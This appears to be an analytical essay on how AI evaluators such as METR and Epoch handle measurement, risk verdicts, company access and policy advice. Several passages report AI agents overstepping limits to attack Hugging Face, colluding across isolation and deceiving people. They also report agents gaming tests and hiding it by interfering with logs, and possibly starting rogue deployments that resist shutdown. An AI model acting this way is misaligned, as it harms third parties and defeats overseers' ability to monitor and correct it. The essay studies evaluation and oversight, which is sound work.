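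The numbers are also much rougher than they look on a chart. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at just under five hours, but in a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. He had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought it made little sense to care whether one model was 20% ahead of another. According to Roose, though, AI companies have competed to beat each other's scores. METR's Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways, a remark quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson.

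By November 2026, a caveat had appeared in a paper's title. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) end the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* with "and are getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

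### Witkin's critique and the answers to it

Careful wording can't fix a bad measurement, and Nathan Witkin thinks METR's measurement is bad. Transformer published an edited version of his critique, and METR did not give Transformer a comment before publication.

Witkin first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. They rarely penalize a single mistake, involve no other people or agents, and take place in settings that don't change on their own. METR itself had listed these differences and scored its tasks for "messiness". On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin argues that this should have been the main result. Many tasks also came from public sources, so models may have seen the solutions in training.

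Witkin is more concerned about the human times. If they are too long, so are the time horizons. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that the typical longer task had about three successful attempts. METR paid the testers by the hour, which rewarded slow work, and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders it timed on jobs from its codebase.

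METR concedes much of this. It says on its page that the human times are probably too long, because testers know less about the task than a professional doing the same work would. Kwa wrote that the team had done "the least work we could" to get a robust enough result, since building tasks and timing people cost so much. Kwa still defends the slope of the line, which shows how quickly horizons grow, but thinks no single model's number matters much. If every human time were three times too long, every horizon would also be three times too long, and the doubling time would stay the same.

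Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. Experts might save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the true line flatter. That is possible, but some of Witkin's own evidence suggests the opposite. METR found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This fixed overhead inflates the measured times of short tasks proportionally more than those of long ones, so removing it would make the line steeper.

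*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, autumn 2026) reanalyzed the trend to account for failed attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

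Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as hard as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two steps look equal on the chart. They also gave each AI a general ability score, as an examiner might for students who sat the same test, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's line seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, but its label in hours is doubtful.

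Neither study answers Witkin's first objection. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they aren't, because tasks that a computer can grade tend to be tidier than real work. Naam compared AI's success on research work inside OpenAI with horizons estimated from Epoch's index of AI capabilities. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's data supported. Naam was testing an extrapolation, not METR's measurements, so the exact ratio is weak evidence about the graph, but a gap that large supports Witkin's point about realism. Naam also credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it.

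### Whether shared beliefs could bias a measurement

Witkin sees the graph's success as a sign of how easily experts accept flawed research when it lends rigor to "a widely accepted narrative". METR's staff share much of that narrative, and it could affect their results through the many decisions they make, including which tasks and testers to use and whether a model cheated.

METR's choices didn't all favor its staff's expectation of fast progress. If that expectation had shaped these choices, most of them should lean toward longer horizons. Using testers who don't know the project does that, but METR also ignores failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages successful times with a geometric mean, which gives a lower figure than an ordinary average; Kwa puts the difference at about 25%. Beth Barnes also told Roose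 that the staff hadn't expected the main result to show "such a clear trend".

A less obvious bias is that researchers tend to look for errors in results that surprise them and accept results that don't. METR went through 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. Kwa's remark about doing the least work needed suggests a lower standard for the time horizons, though Kwa blames the expense. METR has since published follow-up work that makes the graph look less impressive.

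Beliefs can also change in response to data. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI tools had increased the value of their work, and its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this was because they had in mind its earlier finding that people overestimate such gains. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee admits to forecasting too little progress.

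METR's decision to publish the slowdown is good evidence that it will release a number its staff don't like. It is weaker evidence that METR's other numbers are right, because an honest team can still share a blind spot. The result also didn't threaten METR's main concern, since dangerous systems might still arrive a few years after AI tools slowed down expert programmers in early 2025, and publishing it probably helped METR's reputation for independence. Outsiders can't see results that an organization decides not to release. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon for any public model once it has an estimate it "can stand behind", which limits its discretion but doesn't remove it.

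Open data are a better safeguard, because critics can then check the work without trusting anyone's motives. Both reanalyses were possible because METR had released its results. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers. Such a bias could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

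## Whether to say how dangerous a system is

Nobody can tell from a test score, however carefully reported, whether an AI system is safe to use. In June 2026 METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

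That conclusion already goes beyond the scores. METR had picked the tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for them to show one, so METR also relied on what it knew about earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't establish whether the risk is acceptable. Somebody still has to estimate how likely such a model is to cause serious harm and how well the company's safeguards would hold, then decide how much risk people should accept. Test results can help with the estimates, but they can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

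### The cost of a wrong call

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no scientist can avoid it. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

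Suppose an evaluator must either warn the public about a model or say nothing. A false alarm costs F, perhaps because a company delays a useful product and people trust the next warning less. A missed danger costs M. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and silence has an expected cost of p × M. Warning is the cheaper choice when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

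If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so that F = 1 and M = 9, the evaluator should warn when the probability of danger is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Suppose two honest evaluators study the same model and both estimate a 20% chance that it is dangerous. One thinks missing a danger is nine times worse than raising a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, this evaluator's expected loss is 1.8 for staying silent and 0.8 for warning, so they should warn. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so their expected loss is 0.2 for staying silent and 0.8 for warning, and they should stay silent. The evaluators disagree only about how bad each mistake is, but a newspaper would report that they disagree about the model.

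The formula assumes that a warning prevents all of the harm. If companies and governments mostly ignored the warning and it prevented only a third of the harm, the more worried evaluator's threshold would rise from 10% to 25%, and this evaluator should also keep quiet at 20%. How readily an evaluator warns therefore depends partly on whether it expects anyone to act.

None of this permits an evaluator to adjust p. Heather Douglas, the philosopher who did most to revive Rudner's argument from 2000 onward, holds that scientists' values may affect how much evidence they require but must never replace evidence. An evaluator who dreads catastrophe may reasonably warn once the chance of it reaches 10%, but reporting a 5% chance as 10% because the outcome would be terrible is bad measurement.

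### Leaving the judgement to readers

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to people who know what they stand to lose. This is very attractive to an organization that wants to stay neutral. Both evaluators in the example would publish "20%", and a regulator and an investor could each apply their own threshold.

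Rudner anticipated this reply and pointed out that "the probability is 20%" is also a claim that somebody has to accept on imperfect evidence. Douglas added a more practical objection, that researchers make risky judgements long before they have a probability to report. Her best-known example is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who looked at the same liver slides at different times disagreed about which showed tumors. Somebody had to decide how to class the borderline slides, and counting them as tumors makes dioxin look more dangerous.

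AI evaluators also face borderline cases. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts an eight-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails four times, and twice gets a passing score by tricking the program that grades it. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluator counts the two cheating runs as successes, 40% if it counts them as failures, and 50% if it drops them. An agent's time horizon is usually the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so these ten runs could put this agent's above, below or at exactly eight hours, depending on that choice.

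There are reasons for each choice. A run that tricked the grader doesn't show that the agent could do the work, which is a reason to count it as a failure. But the agent might have done the work if cheating had been impossible, so someone who mainly fears underestimating the agent would hesitate to do that. Evaluators should probably publish all three figures, though few readers will repeat more than one.

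A real example with the same structure is METR's November 2026 estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in METR's main analysis, scores rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how difficult the tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

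Nobody has a good method for estimating the probability of the larger dangers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). There are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a company's training may only have taught its models to do well on alignment tests. A precise figure could therefore mislead people more than a cautious sentence.

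METR's published verdicts mostly use words such as "low", "likely" and "plausible". These words reflect how rough the estimates are, but they leave out the probabilities Jeffrey wanted scientists to publish. Most people would call a 1% chance of catastrophe low, but someone who thinks a missed catastrophe is a thousand times worse than a false alarm should warn at about 0.1%. An evaluator that can't give a number could at least give a range, or say which probabilities "low" rules out.

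Readers also can't judge evidence they aren't allowed to see. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. An evaluator that refused on principle to draw conclusions would have very little to publish under this arrangement.

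Cotra, by contrast, thinks that nobody can develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement, and that the science is not yet advanced enough to talk of evaluators verifying or auditing safety. I think the two positions are compatible, because readers gain more from evidence than from a verdict when the evidence can be published, but a reasoned verdict is better than nothing when the evidence must stay secret.

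### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's own reports

Since October 2025, METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own. METR read unredacted drafts and agreed.

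METR's reviewers have since regularly judged the argument separately from the conclusion. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), they thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but could have improved the report with more analysis in places. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), they agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. They distrusted a survey Anthropic had relied on, because METR's own research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. They also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

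Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, and METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one of the original text and one that took the expected changes into account. If METR had only said that it agreed, the review would have achieved much less, and readers would not have learned that its agreement rested partly on reasons of its own, which they had to take on trust.

Repeatedly agreeing with a company's conclusion could be a warning sign. METR might agree with Anthropic because Anthropic is right, or because disagreeing could jeopardize the cooperation METR needs. The reviewers' criticisms support the first explanation, since an evaluator eager to please would be unlikely to call the evidence inadequate. But criticizing an argument is less risky for METR than rejecting its conclusion, so a better test will be whether METR says so when it thinks a risk is too high.

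### The Frontier Risk Report

Reviewing one model when a company releases it misses the risks from models the company already uses internally. METR made this point in January 2025 and tried to address the problem in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR studied the internal models of the four companies that took part, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. It wanted to know what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions and whether safeguards would stop them.

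The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks, public information and what the companies reported about their own use.

The evidence on motive was harder to interpret. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain lasting power. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of harmful tendencies or to staged demonstrations of bad behavior. An evaluator more worried about missing a danger might have given the staged demonstrations more weight, while one more worried about false alarms might have said that agents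 cutting corners to pass a test had shown no motive for going rogue.

METR's main finding was that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months. These claims are more useful than "safe" or "dangerous" because people could recognize if one of them turned out to be wrong. But "plausibly" is still vague, since it could mean one chance in ten or one in two.

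### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's disagreement with Anthropic in November 2026 was over a very small difference. In its public report that August, Anthropic had acknowledged a large speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that a speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

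METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, as Anthropic had argued, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A threshold that a company sets in advance solves the problem of inductive risk when the result is far from the threshold. The company has already decided how much danger justifies an alarm, and the evaluator only has to report whether a model has reached that point. When the estimate is just below the threshold and very uncertain, somebody still has to decide whether "probably not crossed" is reason enough to stay quiet. If the purpose of an early warning is to avoid missing a danger, a serious chance that the model has crossed the threshold should be enough to raise it, even if that chance is well under 50%. By that standard,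 METR's wording was better.

METR's reviewers worked alongside a larger team studying how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work. Most of that team concluded that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. Anthropic staff had said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also measured something different, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

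A verdict can lose its qualifications when others repeat it. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but left out the qualification about well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went much further and read the findings as a sign that AI might be able to improve itself without people in less than a year, probably with terrible results. Mowshowitz, a commentator who was already very worried about AI, also noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, METR's staff did not simply find what their fears had led them to predict.

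Readers could not check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers, which would add to the danger METR was assessing. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different verdict.

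### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems went beyond their tasks and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. Their account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

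The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. The number of agent transcripts they could read grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's planned fixes and its internal inquiry. The investigators answered seven questions about what the agents had done, how they had worked together and why. They did not say whether OpenAI's systems were now safe, and the scope gave them no basis for doing so.

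The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators said they worried that this had made them too charitable about the agents' deceptions. They had caught no deliberate lying, but weren't confident that they would have.

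One investigator gave a much more alarming judgement in a personal essay. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes the incident as a major warning shot that might be the last. The official report gave the facts without this judgement, which kept it uncontroversial, but people who read only the report would not have learned that one of its authors held this view.

### Access as a reason for restraint

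Wijk and colleagues admitted in a footnote that considerations beyond the evidence affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They stood by their substantive claims. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and its comments also led to changes in emphasis and tone. Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described METR and Redwood simply as independent research firms.

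The worry fits into the earlier formula. Suppose that issuing a warning costs the evaluator some access, and that losing this access does harm A, because the evaluator will miss later dangers. A warning now costs A whether or not it is correct, so the evaluator should warn only when

p > (F + A) ÷ (F + M)

With F = 1 and M = 9, an A of 1 raises the threshold from 10% to 20%, and an A of 2 raises it to 30%. An evaluator that cares only about preventing catastrophe can therefore have a good reason to keep quiet about a danger it would otherwise announce. Outsiders can't distinguish this silence from timidity, and the evaluator may not be able to either. The evaluator can also easily overestimate A, since expelling it after a warning would itself draw attention to the company.

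Companies have had different formal powers over evaluators' reports. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, and METR signed off on the final text in the system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities, tests and risks. METR's evidence also came largely from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

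For the Frontier Risk Report, METR needed the companies' approval to disclose any non-public evidence, and companies could withdraw silently. METR admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims. Silent withdrawal is more worrying than the approval requirement, because a company with something to hide has the most reason to use it. Readers who see four companies in a report can't know whether a fifth took part and left, and the remaining companies may look more typical of the industry than they are.

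A company's power to block publication can influence a report even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften sentences before anyone asks them to. A list of redactions wouldn't show this. Possible signs include verdicts consistently milder than what the same people write under their own names, and a difference in tone between reports on companies that grant access and those that don't. Neither proves anything alone, since people are often blunter in personal essays.

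By November 2026 METR had better terms. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to the findings. Anthropic had also begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This makes it easier to tell when an evaluator is withholding something, but the company still controls the evidence and can end the arrangement. Evaluators would have less reason to hold back if their access didn't depend on a company's goodwill. The day before its investigators first went to OpenAI, METR published proposals for what access outsiders should have after such incidents.

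## Whether to recommend policy

In its proposals about access, METR told companies how they ought to behave, which goes further than judging how dangerous their systems are. Epoch AI has ruled out that step. On its *Funders* web page, it answers "No" to the question of whether it lobbies or advocates specific policies.

### Epoch's rule and its threshold example

Epoch AI takes no stance on AI policy, doesn't lobby and makes no policy recommendations. It wants to help governments "enact wiser policies", and it may point out what a policy would do, with the same rigor and transparency as in its other research. The rule was slightly looser in June 2025, when Epoch wrote that it wouldn't "outright make official policy recommendations". The newer wording drops "outright" and "official", so on paper it also rules out hints and informal suggestions.

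Epoch illustrates the rule with a compute threshold, which limits a law or regulation to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. For example, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and gives its developer extra duties. Epoch says it might estimate how many developers a threshold would affect, and point out that the threshold will have to be raised to keep the scope limited.

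"This threshold covers N developers" is a count that anyone with the same records can check. But many companies don't disclose how much computation they used, so Epoch has to estimate it. Epoch also has to decide whether a company that adapts somebody else's model counts as a developer, and whether to count today's developers or those expected in two years.

"A narrow scope requires a higher threshold" is a conditional claim, and arithmetic supports it. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold every year, and lawmakers set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run today. Two years later the largest run is 16 times bigger, so the threshold has fallen to 1/160 of it. A rule written for the few companies at the frontier now also catches many that are far behind. If T₀ is the original threshold and g is the yearly growth in the largest runs, then keeping the same distance from the frontier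 after t years takes a threshold of

T(t) = T₀ × g^t

Someone who wants a broad rule can accept all of Epoch's findings on training runs and still leave the threshold where it is. Recommending a higher threshold also assumes that the rule's scope ought to be narrow, which data on training runs can't establish. Epoch doesn't make that recommendation.

The line is clear on paper, but Epoch could cross it without noticing, for example through its choice of condition. Epoch's example starts from the goal of a limited scope, which AI companies and opponents of broad regulation tend to share. But developers learn over time to get the same ability from less computation, so it is equally true that the threshold will have to fall if the rule is to keep covering every model as capable as today's best. If Epoch published only the first conditional, it would be giving one side an argument. It could include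 both by adding one sentence.

The word "require" is also too strong, because a legislature can keep a rule narrow without changing the compute threshold. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A reader who took Epoch's sentence literally might never consider a revenue test.

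Whether a conditional statement works as a recommendation also depends on the audience. If a legislature has already announced that it wants to regulate only the largest few companies, telling it which rule would achieve that goal works as a recommendation. That seems harmless, since the legislature chose the goal.

Private advice is the hardest case to check. Epoch has consulted for the EU AI Office and the UK's technology department. It prefers to publish its work but makes exceptions for governments on sensitive topics, and it can't reveal the details of upcoming regulation. An official in such a meeting will surely ask what Epoch would do, and outsiders have to trust that Epoch declines to answer.

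### METR's policy record

On its early home page, METR was also neutral about the speed of AI progress, but not about safeguards. It wrote that it aimed to assess risks accurately "rather than advocate for 'faster' or 'slower' AI progress", and it imagined one day certifying companies against voluntary safety standards that it would propose.

Since then it has given three kinds of advice: how to test a system or investigate an incident, what companies should reveal and to whom, and what companies must or must not do with their systems. The third kind depends least on what an evaluator knows and most on how people weigh safety against other things.

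| Date | METR's advice | Addressed to | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to September 2024 | Comments on AI accountability, a risk profile for generative AI, and guidance on misuse | Bodies within the US Commerce Department | Mainly method |
| September 2023 | Responsible scaling policies | AI companies | Substantive, but voluntary |
| October 2024 | Suggestions on security and adversarial testing for a proposed reporting rule | Bureau of Industry and Security | Disclosure, with some method |
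| March 2025 | Priorities for the government's AI Action Plan | White House science office | All three |
| June 2025 | What companies should share about risks from their models | AI companies | Disclosure |
| July 2026 | How outsiders could investigate AI incidents | AI companies | Method and disclosure |
| September 2026 | Testimony on AI agent incidents | US Senate | Mostly facts, with a call for disclosure |

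The responsible scaling policies have probably had the most effect. They are substantive because they govern what a company may do once its models become dangerous, although METR asked for promises, not a law. METR says it prototyped the approach and that many developers have adopted policies built on it, and it still advises companies on them. METR's staff also contributed to two standards for the field. STREAM covers what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, so far for chemical and biological weapons, and AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

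METR made its broadest recommendations to the Trump administration in March 2025. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) gives three reasons for concern: AI systems can work alone for longer and longer, they are getting better at AI research, and they may plausibly acquire goals nobody intended, hide them and resist correction. METR's four priorities included having the government help companies protect their models from theft, and having the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for how and when developers should measure dangerous abilities. METR also wanted better statistics on how much research AI does, for example through new questions in Census Bureau surveys. That last request is close to one Epoch could have made, and METR cited an Epoch article in support of it.

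The remaining priority was regulation, to be prepared now and used "as future circumstances may warrant". Developers would have to report training runs above some threshold of computation or ability, and might have to publish some of their test results. If tests suggested a serious risk was imminent, the government might need to review plans for much larger systems before companies trained them. The most capable models would need stronger security, and officials might want the power to limit their use. METR presented nearly all of these as measures to "consider", and argued that agencies already had the necessary powers.

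METR asked for a reporting threshold that would catch systems that could significantly advance the frontier while excluding "the vast majority of domestic innovation", but it didn't give a number. Epoch could supply the number but wouldn't say that a threshold ought to exist. A government could use METR's help first, to decide what a threshold should cover, and then Epoch's, to set the number.

Both organizations also often make conditional recommendations. Epoch's take the form "if you want a narrow rule, raise the threshold", which leaves the goal to the reader. METR's take the form "if tests show that a model is dangerous, require better security", which leaves the facts open but assumes the goal. METR's form also assumes an answer to how much delay, expense and government power people should accept to make a catastrophe less likely. People disagree a great deal about that, so this form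 is less neutral than Epoch's, though it can look just as neutral because hardly anyone favors catastrophe.

The March 2025 reply shows how arguing for a policy can lead an organization to describe its measurements less precisely. METR sent it four days before publishing its time horizon research, and used the results as evidence. METR told the White House in the reply that the horizon had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, and that extending the trend would imply AI systems doing "month-long tasks at or above the level of human experts" within five more. It didn't mention that the tasks were software tasks, or the condition that its research paper attached to the same forecast. An official who read only the reply would have thought the forecast covered all kinds of work, though this is one sentence in one document, and officials may have wanted a short version.

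METR's later advice stays closer to its own experience. In June 2025 it published its views on what companies should share so that outsiders can see the risks from frontier models. On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed a way to investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log every incident and look deeply into the worst ones, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived anyone or colluded, and whether training had rewarded the behavior. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Because a full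 investigation could take weeks or months, METR suggested narrower early ones to get basic facts to the public sooner.

METR is one of the few organizations that could do this work, so its proposals would increase demand for its own services. This conflict of interest is weaker because METR takes no payment from frontier companies for evaluations, but it could still gain access and influence. METR explained what each kind of access is for, which makes the proposals easier to judge on their merits. For example, tracing an agent's behavior to its training fairly clearly requires seeing the training data.

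### The Senate hearing

On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Much of his testimony recounted the Hugging Face attack. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that he said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that those on a shared message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter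 also called for more public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of incidents involving them.

Marius Hobbhahn, who testified beside Painter, asked for much more. He also runs an organization that tests AI systems, Apollo Research, which he left Epoch to found. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Hobbhahn asked Congress to consider requiring developers to give qualified outside researchers employee-level access throughout development. He also wanted mandatory monitoring and human-readable records of models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and once worked at OpenAI, wanted companies to disclose incident logs and how they divide computing power between safety and other research. He also raised the possibility of limiting what they spend on making AI improve itself.

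Epoch, METR and Apollo therefore form a rough scale of how far each goes in recommending policy. Epoch would have given the senators the numbers, and perhaps the likely effects of a bill. METR gave them an account of the incident and asked for disclosure. Apollo, which has similar expertise, asked for new legal duties. Differences in what the three can measure don't explain this.

### Where US tax law draws the line

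Recommending policy and lobbying are different things in US law. METR is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so its donors can deduct what they give. Such a charity may lobby, but not as a substantial part of what it does. Charities that find "substantial" too vague can choose a sliding scale instead. They may then spend on lobbying up to 20% of their first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of the rest, to a maximum of $1 million. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* puts METR's 2024 expenses at $8,234,524. If METR had chosen the scale, and all of that had counted, its limit would have been about

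$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $336,700 = $561,700

Under the tax rules that go with the scale, a message to legislators or their staff is lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A message to the public is lobbying if it also urges people to act, for instance by calling their senator. Agency rules are not legislation, so a charity can ask an agency to change a draft rule without lobbying in this sense.

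Nonpartisan analysis is also exempt, even if it supports or opposes a bill, as long as it presents the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinions. The charity has to distribute it beyond people who are already on one side, and may not directly urge readers to act. Another exemption covers technical advice or assistance that a legislative committee has requested in writing.

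Epoch's three sentences get different results under this test. If a bill sets a compute threshold, telling a senator that it covers N developers reflects no view on the bill, and saying that a narrow scope needs a higher threshold probably doesn't either. Telling the senator to raise the threshold is lobbying, but the same advice at the end of a full and balanced study published for everyone usually isn't. If the threshold were in an agency's draft rule instead of a bill, even the advice on its own wouldn't be lobbying. Tax law would therefore let Epoch recommend a great deal, and Epoch's own rule is much stricter than its legal status requires.

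METR's public record appears to contain little or no lobbying by this definition. Its advice to companies is not about legislation, and its replies to agencies are about rules and plans. The subcommittee invited Painter to testify, and a general call for disclosure does not refer to a specific bill. METR's log of its announcements lists no endorsement of a bill. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, a separate law that requires lobbyists to register, covers some contacts with the executive branch but excludes testimony to committees and replies to published requests for comment.

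That doesn't show what METR staff say to legislators in private. ProPublica lists Painter as a "member of policy staff" in 2024, but policy work isn't necessarily lobbying. ProPublica's summary doesn't include the schedule of the tax return where charities report lobbying.

A promise not to lobby is therefore a weak one. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded, can make it too. A footnote in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum executive director's testimony to a House subcommittee on AI and cybersecurity, mentions that the Forum has "a policy against lobbying". The Forum adopted that policy by choice, since it is registered as a trade association, a kind of nonprofit that may lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Epoch stands apart because it also gives up recommendations.

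### Pielke's four roles

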